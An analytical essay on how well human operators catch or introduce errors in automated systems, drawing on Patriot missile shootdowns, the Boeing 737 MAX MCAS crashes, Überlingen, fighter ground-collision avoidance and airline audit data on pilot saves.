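Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where mistaking one object for another is much more likely. The Army originally advised against using the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. After Patriot's first combat use against missiles, in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

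Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and would have been aimed at the battery itself. The battery fired, killing both crew members.

The misclassification had several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were wide, according to a British minister who summarised the inquiry's findings for Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which would have marked it as an ally, was not working. Investigators suspected a power failure, and the equipment had appeared normal to the aircrew, so they had no reason to take precautions (FlightGlobal, 2004).

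The battery was also operating without its normal links to other units, because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The reports call this autonomous mode, which is different from the automatic firing mode. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained. According to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery when the missile hit. British investigators, whom Ding quotes, said the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage.

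The Tornado's loss counts as an error the operators failed to catch. Patriot misidentified the aircraft, the crew accepted the classification, and the system would have fired on the same classification if left in automatic mode. There is little evidence that a better crew would have caught the mistake. American officers in 1979 and 1980 could reject false warnings because other sensors contradicted their displays, but the Patriot crew had no such contradiction to notice. The missing transponder reply was consistent with a hostile missile. The people who might have known that a Tornado was due were hard to reach, and waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

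The US and UK governments each emphasised the other side's equipment in their accounts of the shootdown, and neither described a crew that ignored good evidence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, US Central Command stressed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary listed Patriot's classification criteria first among the contributory factors, ahead of its rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reproduces the full list of eight factors, in which the Tornado's transponder comes sixth.

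### The US Navy F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could then select a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

A little over a week after the Tornado's loss, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from a battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile flew to where the false target should have been, switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

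An Army board of inquiry judged that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. By that account, he failed to catch an error he could have caught. Hawley considers the finding hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they had hit an aircraft.

The order itself raises a different problem. With the launchers on standby, the false track was harmless, and Patriot would not have fired if everyone had left it alone. Measured against the machine as the crews had set it up that day, the order was an introduced error. Measured against Patriot in its ordinary automatic mode, with launchers ready, the crews merely failed to prevent a shot that it would have taken anyway. The first comparison seems fairer, because the standby arrangement was in force and was there to prevent exactly this. However, the director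 did not misjudge the target. Either he did not know which mode the batteries were in or he forgot, and so the human approval that commanders had just added to the system became the trigger. (This account of the board's work is Hawley's, and he disagreed with its main recommendation.)

The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission would have been too slow against most ballistic missiles. In Hawley's view, the rule took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

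### What Hawley blamed

The Army asked its research laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. Hawley, who led the work, traced part of the problem to Patriot's automatic mode, which is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement already under way. As in the process plants Bainbridge described, operators had to do the work the automation left to them, including the ambiguous cases that the software handled worst.

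Hawley also identifies misuse, meaning unwarranted trust in the automation, as a major contributor to both losses, and he blames the Army for it more than the crews. Commanders taught that the system was reliable. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and after 1991 the Army cut training and used less experienced crews. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews' acceptance of Patriot's classifications resembles what experimenters call automation bias, but the crews were also following their training.

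Hawley concludes that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever official policy says about human control. He is not neutral, since he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode and it ignored him. But a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley also reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of Patriot's software, particularly when events did not follow the test script, even though the Army had by then added such cases to its training.

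### Did procurement set the crews up to fail?

In 1988 the first leaks from the Vincennes inquiry led to stories such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which reported that overwrought sailors had misread good radar data. Ding, a political scientist, argues that such explanations leave out earlier causes in how the American military buys software. It has typically used the waterfall method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and users have little say until the final tests, when changes are slow and expensive. Confusing displays therefore remain when the system enters service. Hazards that an experienced operator would have spotted go unnoticed, and testers find others that nobody fixes.

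His evidence is strongest for the Tornado. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly in Iraq and that training exercises had already exposed the problem. The board said it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, as it did with the Tornado. The Army neither corrected this fault nor taught its operators about it, which matters when judging the crew's failure to catch the error.

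The F/A-18 shootdown fits the argument less well. Ding accepts that the false tracks, which he attributes to radars operating close together, would have been hard to discover during development. The fatal order also depended on an arrangement commanders had improvised days earlier, so operators could not have tested it years before, however closely the contractor consulted them. Better displays might still have reminded the director which mode his batteries were in.

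Vincennes lies somewhere between the two. Jaffe's memory of arguing for a climb indicator comes from an interview long after the event, when he knew the outcome. But Crowe, who defended the crew and praised Aegis, also recommended in 1988 that the Navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had finished its interviews about Aegis before the shootdown. It found that the Navy had tested the system under unrealistic conditions, and that crews could guess roughly when and from where a simulated attack would come.

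The design of the displays made it more likely that the crew would mistakenly see a descent, but it did not make the mistake inevitable. Others on Vincennes read the altitude correctly from the same equipment, at least until the last minute, and the adviser could have checked the crucial report by looking down. Ding doubts that a more experienced crew would have done much better in either case. That is persuasive for the Tornado, where the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check, but much less so for Vincennes.

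His broader claim that the waterfall method causes accidents is hard to establish from these cases. If most American military software was built this way, the method also produced systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. His contrasting example is planning software that the Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and that worked well during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But that was a single 17-day mission, and the software scheduled flights rather than choosing targets.

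Official inquiries probably understate the designers' part. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. Military officers usually run these boards, and they tend to examine what other officers did during the incident. This does not change where the error originated in each case, but it does affect the remedy. If a navy had replaced the crew of Vincennes but kept the displays, the next crew would have faced the same risk of error.

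### Flight 752 and USS Gettysburg

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the system after the unit moved, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to his superiors, got no reply and fired without the required approval. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised the report for offering too little evidence.

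If Iran's account is accurate, people were responsible for both the false direction and the unauthorised shot. Procedure required a superior to approve each launch, but nothing in the equipment stopped the operator from firing when his message went unanswered, so no second person reviewed the decision.

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation faulted the captain's decision to fire, given the information available on the ship, but also found problems with the ship's identification equipment and too little training with the carrier group. The case is mixed because the crew failed to make up for faulty equipment, as the Patriot crew also failed to do with the Tornado, and overlooked information that should have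 stopped them from firing, as the Vincennes crew did.

### The shots that crews did not take

All of these cases come from inquiries, which begin when somebody fires at the wrong target. When a crew correctly refuses to fire, there is no shootdown to investigate. The record of nuclear warnings has the opposite problem, since it contains only false alarms that people stopped.

The documents do record some withheld shots, usually as background to something else. The decision by the captain of USS Sides, for example, is on record because investigators wanted to know why the captain of Vincennes had decided differently. Fogarty's team counted 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf issued to aircraft and other contacts in the month before the shootdown, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in one week that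 July. Crews were evidently leaving large numbers of aircraft alone, including some that looked threatening. But a count of challenges doesn't show how often a crew came close to firing, or whether the reason to hold back came from a person or a machine.

In one such encounter, on 8 June 1988, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft approaching Dubai. It was a British Airways flight, and when its pilot turned as the ship directed, it had a near miss with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. Without the near miss, there would have been no protest and probably no record of the encounter.

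There is even less evidence for Patriot. Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. He counts 11 engagements in 2003, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. If Patriot's proposed targets had been wrong in that same proportion, then under the break-even rule a crew that stopped half of the wrong shots could have refused one in nine of the correct ones without increasing the total number of errors. But refusing a correct shot might do far more harm than that count allows for. In 1991, because of a timing fault in its software, Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

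The calculation also uses the wrong total, because the 11 engagements include only those that crews allowed or failed to stop and leave out any they prevented. If Patriot crews had rejected 20 false targets that spring, their record would look very different, but the inquiries into the two aircraft they shot down would not have changed.

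## Aircraft cases in which the same kind of fault was caught, missed or made worse

What the USS Sides crew did is only a rough guide to what another crew might have done aboard the Vincennes. The Boeing 737 MAX allows a closer comparison, because two crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault on consecutive days in October 2018. The first crew landed safely and the second crashed. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian crew met a similar fault on another 737 MAX and also crashed.

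### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS activated if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a single sensor showed too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It then moved the stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, to bring the nose down.

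Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later, so a sensor stuck at a high value could trigger it repeatedly. Two cut-out switches disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to trim by hand.

The same false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's displayed speed and altitude differ from the first officer's. The crew therefore faced several apparent faults, only one of which was moving the aircraft.

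MCAS followed its design but acted on false data, so its output was wrong. If the pilots had not resisted, it would have put the aircraft into a dive. A crew that fought MCAS unsuccessfully therefore failed to catch an error rather than introducing one.

### Three crews

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
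| **Gap between the two sensors** | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| **Pilots in the cockpit** | Three | Two | Two |
| **Guidance on MCAS** | None | None | Issued after the first crash |
| **Response** | Electric trim, then cut-out | Electric trim only | Electric trim, cut-out, then electric trim again |
| **Outcome** | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

On Lion Air 043, from Bali to Jakarta, the crew countered MCAS several times with electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the trim switches to cut-out. He then restored the power, the problem came back almost at once, and he cut it again. He could tell from this that something was driving the trim motor, but he had no way of knowing what.

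He also had help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. Unnamed sources in HeraldNet's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved Lion Air 737 day before crash* said that this pilot told the crew to cut power to the motor, a checklist step that pilots must memorise. *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019) reported that Indonesian investigators later confirmed he was aboard and qualified on the 737 MAX. The captain had asked the off-duty crew for assistance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The investigators called the captain's decision to carry on to Jakarta "highly unusual".

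The captain caught the error on his own flight but did not fully report it. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude warnings and a light for the control-feel system. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) recounts that he left out the stick shaker, the nose-down trim and the use of the cut-out switches. The maintenance engineer did not realise how serious the fault was, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. The official findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives list the captain's incomplete report as a contributing factor, because it left the engineers and the next crew without information they needed.

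The crew of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS with electric trim and then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from acting for almost two minutes. They then retracted the flaps, probably unaware that this would let MCAS act again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it while the first officer struggled to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reports that the captain handed over the controls without explaining how he had been managing the trim. The crew only partly corrected the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

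The crew's long resistance shows how hard it is to supervise a machine that repeats the same error. A pilot with a 95% chance of fully countering each activation has only about a 36% chance of countering 20 in a row, but cutting the power has to work only once.

On Ethiopian 302, the captain partly countered the first MCAS movement and fully countered the second. The crew then used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. Chandra and colleagues describe the forces as too great to manage. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief nose-up electric trim inputs, so the crew had probably restored power to the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

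Restoring the power made things worse, at least at that moment, than leaving the switches in cut-out would have. Like the order to make the Patriot launchers ready, it allowed an automated system to act after people had stopped it from doing so, but the Ethiopian aircraft was already in serious trouble and its crew needed some way to raise the nose. Compared with what MCAS would have done alone, the crash was a case of a missed fault in which the crew had completed half of the correction.

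### The four-second assumption

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counter it. According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed they would take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The crew of Lion Air 043 took three minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS.

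That comparison is slightly unfair to Boeing, because the crew responded with electric trim well before they found the cut-out switches. But even the trim response took the crew of Lion Air 610 up to eight seconds. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

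Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it and watching how pilots responded. Engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test lacked the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments that caused most of the confusion in the real event. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple warnings would affect pilots' responses. It added that the assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and that Boeing used them for all its models. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that the NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and that its chairman stressed it had not analysed the pilots' own actions.

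Earlier evidence suggested that a few seconds was optimistic. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1997 simulator study by Beringer and Harris in which the trim of a small aircraft ran away nose-up. The 25 pilots took 10.46 seconds on average to respond, and all but one took more than three seconds. They then needed another 35 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker that fixed the problem. These were private pilots in a light aircraft, so the figures don't transfer directly to airline crews. However, in a 2005 study, Au described failures, including runaway trim, to airline pilots sitting in front of a poster of a 737 cockpit, and they also had trouble identifying the failures and recalling the right steps.

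The "major" rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously, according to the Indonesian conclusions that AirInsight quotes. In terms of the break-even rule, Boeing took *d*, the chance that an operator corrects the machine, to be close to 1, which made reducing *p*, the machine's own error rate, seem less urgent. The redesign relies much less on the pilots. Boeing says that MCAS now needs both sensors to agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can overcome with the control column.

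### Why one crew coped

Roger Cox, a retired American crash investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one Lion Air crew could deal with the problem when the next could not.

Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, and both flights had the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments. Secrecy about MCAS and the number of warnings therefore can't explain why the two flights ended differently, though either could still have been a cause of the crash. Ignorance of MCAS and confusing warnings probably made the task harder for both crews, but comparing the crews can't reveal the effect of something they shared.

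The most visible difference is the third pilot, who had no controls to hold or radio calls to answer and so could think about what the trim was doing. On Lion Air 610, the captain gave the first officer both the checklists and the radio, contrary to standard procedure, and the crew kept answering routine calls while they were losing control.

The crews also performed differently. The captain of Lion Air 043 noticed that his instruments disagreed with the first officer's, but neither pilot on Lion Air 610 appears to have done so. Both pilots on Lion Air 610 had negative remarks in their training records, and the official findings say the same weaknesses reappeared in the accident. But investigators were looking for weaknesses in the crew that crashed, and had less reason to examine the records of the crew that landed.

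The Ethiopian 302 crash is harder to explain by a lack of information alone, because the FAA had issued an emergency directive after the first crash telling pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian investigators still held that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or suitable training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The NTSB objected that Boeing had given every operator information on MCAS four months earlier. The French investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed about the part MCAS had played but wanted a fuller analysis of what the crew did before it activated.

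The American and Ethiopian agencies each had a national interest in the answer, since the aircraft was built in the United States and Ethiopia owned the airline. But their positions are compatible, because a written instruction can be correct and still be of little use to two pilots who have never practised it and have only a few minutes, with the stick shaker going throughout.

The third pilot and the skill of the crew are both plausible explanations for the different outcomes of the two Lion Air flights, and nobody can separate their effects because both changed between the flights. The third pilot seems to have mattered more, if the unnamed sources are right that he suggested the decisive step.

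### Qantas 72 and other repeated faults

On 7 October 2008, false angle-of-attack readings also disrupted a Qantas Airbus A330, but this aircraft was cruising high above the ground. A flaw in the flight-control software let brief spikes in the data through, and the aircraft twice pitched down suddenly. The captain never worked out why. Chandra and colleagues describe how he flew by hand, used the first officer's display and the standby instruments because his own were unreliable, and decided that none of the caution messages that kept appearing needed urgent action. He diverted and landed. Many of the occupants had left their seat belts off, and twelve people were seriously injured, but nobody died.

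The captain caught the error but could not diagnose or remove it. He had a third pilot aboard and far more time than the 737 MAX crews. The case still shows that a pilot can protect an aircraft from a fault he doesn't understand if he has other instruments he can trust and enough altitude to use them.

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists three older cases in which the aircraft's nose-up trim opposed a crew pushing the nose down. At Moscow in 1991 and Paris Orly in 1994, the crews regained control after violent manoeuvres. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew introduced an error by accidentally selecting the mode for abandoning a landing, then engaged the autopilot while that mode was still active. The autopilot trimmed the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

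In another group of cases, Airbus A320 crews apparently confused two ways of setting a descent. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot who wanted a slope of 3.0 degrees instead set a much steeper descent of 3,000 feet per minute. The crew caught the mistake, but only after the aircraft had gone below its minimum altitude. At Strasbourg in 1992, the evidence suggests that a crew entered 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed. Much the same error introduced by a crew can therefore end in a recovery or a fatal crash, though Gawron doesn't explain in these brief entries why one crew noticed in time.

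### Überlingen

The crews at San Diego and Strasbourg gave the machine a wrong instruction, but over Überlingen, in southern Germany, a crew disregarded a correct instruction from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, which coordinates between two aircraft so that it can instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

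A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone with some of his equipment down for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued a command to climb. The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The cargo crew also descended, following a command from their own TCAS. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

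If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The Russian crew's decision was therefore a false override, but they did not reject the machine on a hunch. They had to choose between TCAS and an air traffic controller with authority over them, and German investigators found that the rules on which to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now explicitly give the TCAS instruction priority.

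The controller, like the off-duty pilot on Lion Air 043, was an extra observer, but he made matters worse. The off-duty pilot could see the same cockpit as the crew, whereas the controller had a radar picture that updated only every several seconds and did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. Under FAA guidance, pilots should begin responding to TCAS within five seconds, which leaves no time to resolve a conflict between its instructions and the controller's.

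### When the machine supervises the pilot

In some fighters the usual roles are reversed, and the pilot flies while an automatic system corrects potentially fatal errors. The US Air Force began introducing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and continually calculates the last moment at which it could pull up in time. If the pilot has not acted by then, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands back control. The pilot can override it.

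The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is meant mainly for pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. A warning would not help an unconscious pilot. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Air Force has credited the system with saving roughly a dozen pilots and their aircraft. That figure may include a few pilots who would have pulled up unaided at the last moment, but recorded flight paths make these saves easier to verify than most saves by people.

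The machine can also make the equivalent of a false override by taking control from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Fighter pilots sometimes fly very low on purpose, so a cautious system would keep interrupting them. Its designers therefore put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing collisions, and made it wait until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. It can still activate unnecessarily, for example if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

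The break-even rule shows why this restraint matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot is heading for a fatal crash on one flight in 100,000 and the system always prevents it. If a needless pull-up counted as much as a crash, the system could intervene needlessly on no more than about one flight in 100,000. If a crash did a thousand times as much harm, the limit would rise to about one flight in 100. Applying the rule to the real system would require counting its nuisance activations as well as its saves. MCAS had a much worse balance of harms, because a needless activation pushed the aircraft towards the ground.

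### Twenty incidents, five accidents and no rate

In a review for the FAA, Chandra and colleagues examined how airline crews respond when systems malfunction. Their search of a confidential database of reports by pilots and others returned 456 records. They discarded those with too little detail, then read the rest in random order until they had 20 about malfunctions that could affect control of the aircraft.

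Crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of the 20 incidents, and in nearly all of them they could not fix it in flight. Most diverted or turned back. On one flight, an engine's automatic throttle advanced by itself and a low-fuel-pressure warning light came on although the tanks held plenty of fuel. No checklist covered the combination, so the crew returned to the airport. In such cases, crews helped by ceasing to rely on a faulty system and landing, but the reviewers found that it was difficult to decide when to stop troubleshooting.

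One crew made an error and later recovered from it. Before takeoff, they misread the list of faults an aircraft can legally fly with and departed in an unsafe aircraft. On the final approach, the first officer's switch failed to disconnect the autopilot. The crew realised that this resulted from their earlier decision, and the captain took over using his own controls, which still worked.

The five accidents were Qantas 72, Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302, US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32. The last two were engine failures that everyone survived. US Airways 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after hitting birds, and an engine on Qantas 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart in 2010. The reviewers observed that the more experienced crews had better outcomes. But those crews also faced different faults, in some cases had more time or more pilots, and were probably all native English speakers. The reviewers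 acknowledge these differences and call their observations somewhat speculative. FAA officials chose the five accidents, so the sample can't show how often experienced crews fail.

Studies of larger sets of cases have reported percentages, but these depend heavily on how the cases were selected and how the categories were defined. Burian and Barshi judged that crews had handled the situation well in 25 of 107 incident reports. Most of the 20 reports that Chandra and colleagues chose described crews who found and followed a suitable checklist. Roelen and Wever studied 476 accidents and classed 25% of crew responses in the oldest aircraft as inappropriate, compared with 4% in the newest. They counted a response as inappropriate if it departed from the manufacturer's manual, even when the pilots had followed their own airline's instructions.

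Lion Air 043 shows that a crew could stop MCAS without knowing it existed, and Ethiopian 302 that publishing a procedure did not guarantee that a crew would complete it. But one success in three flights doesn't mean that crews would stop MCAS a third of the time, because investigators selected these flights after two of them crashed. Observers on ordinary flights have recorded malfunctions as a threat on about one flight in five, and hardly any of those flights lead to an inquiry. Even Lion Air 043 had no report of its own, although Indonesian rules required an investigation. It is described in the report on the next day's crash, and few people would have heard of it if engineers had repaired the aircraft overnight.

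## Surveys of ordinary flights and the saves that accident records leave out

When an airline crew deals with a fault and lands normally, there is usually no investigation. Accident files therefore contain many errors that crews introduced or failed to catch, but few that they caught. The record of nuclear alarms has the opposite gap.

The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) gives two further reasons why saves go unrecorded. Pilots and air traffic controllers regard coping with routine disturbances as part of the job, which discourages them from reporting it. Reporting systems also have detailed codes for errors but far fewer for recoveries, which tend to be recorded only as free text. Even the codes for good actions can mislead, because an action such as rejecting a takeoff is safer than continuing in some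 circumstances and more dangerous in others.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of regulators, industry and researchers, found very few sources of data on pilots overcoming problems. It also found that pilots do this often and that the aviation system depends on it.

### The claim that human error is behind 80% of accidents

People who want to automate aircraft often cite a statistic that human error is implicated in 70 to 80% of accidents. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, attributes it to a 2001 work by Wiegmann and Shappell on civil and military aviation. The figure depends on which accidents and people the count includes. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, cite statistics that list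 the flight crew as a causal factor in just over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft.

"Implicated" means that a human error was among the causes, not that the machine would have been safe without the human. Lion Air 610 would count, although its crew failed to catch an error rather than introducing one. The percentage therefore includes both errors that people introduced and errors they failed to catch.

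The share of accidents attributed to human error can also be high because pilots are doing well. Suppose that machines fail 1,000 times and pilots recover from 990 failures. The other ten end in accidents, and investigators could reasonably cite the pilots in every one. Human error would then be implicated in 100% of accidents, although there would have been 1,000 accidents without pilots.

The statistic has still influenced plans for new aircraft. In a 2016 paper on flying taxis, which Holbrook and colleagues quote, Uber called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. That follows only if autonomous aircraft would also catch the problems that pilots catch now, and accident records can't show how many problems pilots catch.

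### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines can learn more about ordinary flights from a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on scheduled flights. Researchers at the University of Texas began developing the method with Delta Air Lines in 1994. Merritt and Klinect explain in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006) that crews must be sure nobody will punish them for what the observer sees. Otherwise they would be on their best behaviour, and the airline would learn little.

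Observers record threats and errors separately. A threat comes from outside the crew, such as a storm, a malfunction or a controller's mistake. An error is an action or omission by the crew that departs from what they or their airline intended. For each error, the observer notes who made it, whether anyone detected it and what happened next. An error that the crew handles badly can lead to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying too fast on the approach or turning onto the wrong taxiway.

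Merritt and Klinect give results from 4,532 flights that observers audited between 2002 and 2006.

| What observers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| **Threats per flight** | 4.2 |
| **Threats that did not lead to a crew error** | About 90% |
| **Crew errors per flight** | About 3 |
| **Flights with at least one crew error** | About 80% |
| **Errors the crew did not detect or did not respond to** | About 45% |
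| **Errors that led to another error or an undesired state** | About 25% |
| **Flights with an undesired aircraft state** | About one-third |

Crews therefore noticed and acted on about 55% of their own errors. This is one of the few measurements of how often operators catch mistakes in ordinary work, but it does not cover errors made by the machine. The share of errors that were harmless was higher than 55%. Only 25% led to anything worse, so at least 20% must have drawn no response and done no damage.

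The 90% figure for threats is an even poorer measure of saves. Merritt and Klinect class a threat as successfully managed unless it contributes to a crew error, so a storm that would have missed the aircraft anyway could count as a success.

Crews did not always act on a problem they had noticed. About 5% of flights had an unstable approach, in which the aircraft was outside the limits for a safe landing, and crews abandoned only 5% of those approaches. Merritt and Klinect believe that the other crews knew they were outside the limits and landed anyway, either to save time and fuel or out of poor judgement. Almost all of those landings presumably ended well, which makes the habit easy to keep.

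A better detection rate does not necessarily mean safer flying either. Klinect's *LOSA Data Analysis* compares two audits of an airline that set out to fix the problems found in the first. The share of flights with an unstable approach fell from 11% to 4%, and the share with a checklist error fell from 50% to 24%. But the share of errors that crews missed or ignored rose from 38% to 61%. Perhaps the airline had eliminated many of the errors that crews used to notice, and those that remained were harder to spot.

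Audits don't record errors that neither the crew nor the observer notices. Observers also can't see what would have happened if the crew had done nothing.

### NASA's ratio of 157,000 to one

Holbrook's presentation uses audit data in a thought experiment about how much accident statistics leave out. It runs as follows:

1. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, and 388 ended in accidents.
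2. If human error was implicated in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310.
3. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the remaining flights, they did so on about 48.8 million.
4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction for every accident involving human error.

Holbrook used this calculation to argue that discussing only errors and failures ignores most of what people do in the system. The calculation supports that point. The NASA team later made a stronger claim in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. They wrote that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each human error that contributed to an accident. This suggests that each of those 48.8 million flights needed saving.

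Many of them probably did not. In one of Klinect's examples of an unexpected malfunction, an amber warning light came on during taxiing for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that mainly supplies power on the ground. The flight engineer reset the switch, but the light stayed on, and the crew decided that an air inlet door was probably not quite shut. They took off without running the required checklist, and the light stayed on until landing. Observers counted this as a mismanaged malfunction, but it did no apparent harm.

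The ratio also compares every intervention, however minor, with only those errors that ended in an accident. Counting every error instead would be equally unfair, because it would make pilots look dangerous when most of their errors were trivial or soon corrected. At three errors per flight, crews would have made about 730 million errors over the same 244 million departures, or 15 for every flight on which they managed a malfunction.

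A fair comparison would weigh the accidents pilots prevented against the accidents they caused. The result depends on what fraction of pilots' interventions prevented an accident.

| Interventions that averted an accident | Accidents averted in ten years | Compared with the 310 involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | About 48,800 | 157 times as many |
| **1 in 10,000** | About 4,880 | 16 times as many |
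| **1 in 157,000** | About 310 | Equal |
| **1 in 1,000,000** | About 49 | About one-sixth as many |

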